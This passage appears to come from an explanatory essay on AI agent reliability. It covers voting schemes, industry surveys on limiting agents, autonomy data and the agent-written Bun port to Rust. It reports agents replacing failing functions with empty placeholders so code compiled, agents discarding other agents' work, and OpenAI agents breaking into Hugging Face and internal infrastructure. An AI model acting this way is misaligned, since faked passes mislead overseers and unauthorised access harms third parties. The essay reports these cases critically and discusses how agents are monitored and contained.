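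The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. When the model wrote more than about 700 tokens for such a simple move, it was usually repeating itself without making progress, and about one in ten of those answers was wrong. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But it removed many of the cases in which two answers to the same step were both wrong, which can lead a vote to pick a wrong answer.

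The system solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. A more accurate reasoning model would have cost more, even if it had never made a mistake.

Each move needed at least three answers, so the whole solution took more than three million. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the formula, a billion-step task would need a lead of four for the same 99.9 percent, so it would cost about 1,300 times as much for a thousand times as many steps. Assigning more moves to each call is far more expensive, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, a fully correct answer would be so rare that the total cost would rise more than 10,000-fold.

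Errors were mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. In the full solution, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that on a long task, one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin the result. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make repeated errors less likely.

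### Why bookkeeping doesn't divide like a puzzle

A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose it to test whether a system can carry out a plan without error, and they supplied the plan. Unlike in most office work, the next move depends only on the position of the 20 disks, every move has one right answer, and two answers can be compared character by character.

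Parts of a bookkeeper's job come close, such as copying the invoice number, date and amount from a bill. The task needs only the bill, and it is easy to check whether three copies match. A firm could reasonably have an agent read each bill repeatedly until one version led by two or three votes, and send the bill to a clerk if the readings kept disagreeing.

The rest of the job is harder to divide. The agent needs both documents to notice that a payment notice contradicts a bill, and it may not know in advance which two of 35 files disagree. Deciding how to treat an unusual foreign bill may depend on a policy, last year's practice and an email from the supplier. If the model misreads the policy the same way each time, voting will not catch the mistake. No one knows at the start how many steps the month's work will take, because each discrepancy adds more steps.

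Meyerson and colleagues treat this as an open question. They tried a version in which the model also proposes ways to split the task and votes on them, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Multiplication has a single right answer that a calculator can confirm, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on work that requires judgement.

### How organisations limit their agents

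For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Respondents most often named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. The researchers found that teams put unreliable agents into use by restricting what the agents can do.

In the survey's best-known result, 68 percent of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent take fewer than five. These shares come from the 60 of 306 respondents who answered the question about a system in production or on trial, so 68 percent is about 41 systems. With so few, chance alone could move the figure by about 12 points either way. The researchers also recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and their own networks. Most importantly, they collected the answers between July and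 October 2025, and the models of that time are several generations old.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance and left the agent to carry out each part. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes have no outside effect. Automated tests then checked the agent's work before that work went any further.

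Other teams limit the harm from a mistake. An agent that investigates software failures can read the company's live systems but not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. Another agent has the same access rights as the employee it is helping. About half of the agents in the survey served their organisation's own staff. Some teams chose this because errors have less serious consequences there and experts are nearby.

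Some teams use a second model to choose which results a person should review. The model scores each result, and an expert checks those with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 results are wrong, and the second model flags 25 results that include 16 of the 20. If the expert corrects those 16, 96 of the 100 results will be right after the expert has reviewed only the 25 flagged ones. The random sample shows whether the scores are still reliable, but it takes time. At a rate of four errors per 75 unflagged results, an expert who checks ten a month will find about one error every two months.

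These arrangements partly replace testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. That works if teams discover mistakes quickly, but the team with the insurance agent may learn of one only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is late.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses more recent data from the company's own records, covering its coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that customers build on its models. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

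People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction.

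Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that how long people let agents run depends on trust and habit as well as on the models' limits. However, short turns don't show that longer ones would have succeeded, and Anthropic benefits if customers use its agents more.

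Outside Claude Code, the company examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents. About 80 percent came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Another Claude model classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. People were involved less often in complex work (67 percent of actions) than in the simplest (87 percent), even though agents fail more at complex work. Approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

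Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 210-step job, like the expense claim on which Claude Opus 4.6 got the date wrong, would include one or two irreversible actions on average. An owner can still have the agent stop for approval at those points and do everything else alone.

OpenAI's researchers rely on agents much more heavily. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, too much for people to have watched every step. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

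An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. The researcher may have changed her mind or supplied a fact that only she knew. Also, a classifier identified the interventions, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Even so, these expert users had some of the best available models, and researcher and agent worked together on most of the long tasks that succeeded.

### Eleven days with one engineer

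The largest published success also had a person in charge. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the language of most web pages. Its creator had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves the programmer to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 worth of computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.)

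At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found that the new code compiled but would free the same piece of memory twice.

Bun's existing tests made much of this possible. They were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. They make more than a million checks on each of Linux, macOS and Windows. Passing them was an exact definition of success for the agents, and each failed test became a specific task to assign. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all platforms, after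 confirming by hand that the agents hadn't skipped any.

At an earlier stage, when the goal was to get the code to compile, some agents had replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled, but the functions did nothing. Sumner responded with changes to the instructions, including a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems like this and adjusting the process when he found one.

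Users and developers have found 19 faults that the translation introduced and a million checks missed. All have since been fixed. In one, a placeholder number had cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some projects exceeded. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

The result has held up in use. Willison (2026) found in July that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already ran on the Rust version. The Bun project has since released that version as Bun 1.4.

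The port is evidence of what agents can do when they have an excellent check on their work, an older program to copy and an expert watching the process. The firm with 40 suppliers has none of these for next month's invoices.

### Work that agents had no permission to do

Within about two minutes of the start of the main translation run, some of Sumner's agents also used commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work, so he told them to stop using those commands. Later, when the tests threatened to overload the machine, he enforced memory and processing limits through the operating system because the job needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", but the machine still crashed several times.

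The damage there was limited to one project. In July 2026, OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended.

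A success rate would not have revealed this, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems to complete a task can still be scored as successful unless the grader also checks how it reached the result. Reliability can make matters worse, since an agent that succeeds on every run but oversteps in the same way each time has a perfect pass^k and does the harm every time. On ShellBench, one in ten runs with entirely correct answers broke a safety rule, though mostly with far smaller consequences.

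Retries and voting offer no protection either, because they select for the right result. Suppose the firm's agent is missing an invoice and, to get it, enters the supplier's billing system without permission. The books will balance and pass a check on the totals, but the firm may face a claim from the supplier. In the cost formula, the loss from such an act belongs in L, but it doesn't depend on p, the chance that the reconciliation is right.

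Limiting an agent's access helps. Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into small steps makes agents easier to contain, because each call needs only the information and tools for its own step. OpenAI's experience shows that such limits can fail even at a company that builds the models, so somebody also has to monitor what the agent does. The firm's agent needs only to read bills and bank statements and draft entries, so the firm can withhold the rights to release payments, send email or log in to anything outside the firm, however well the agent scores.
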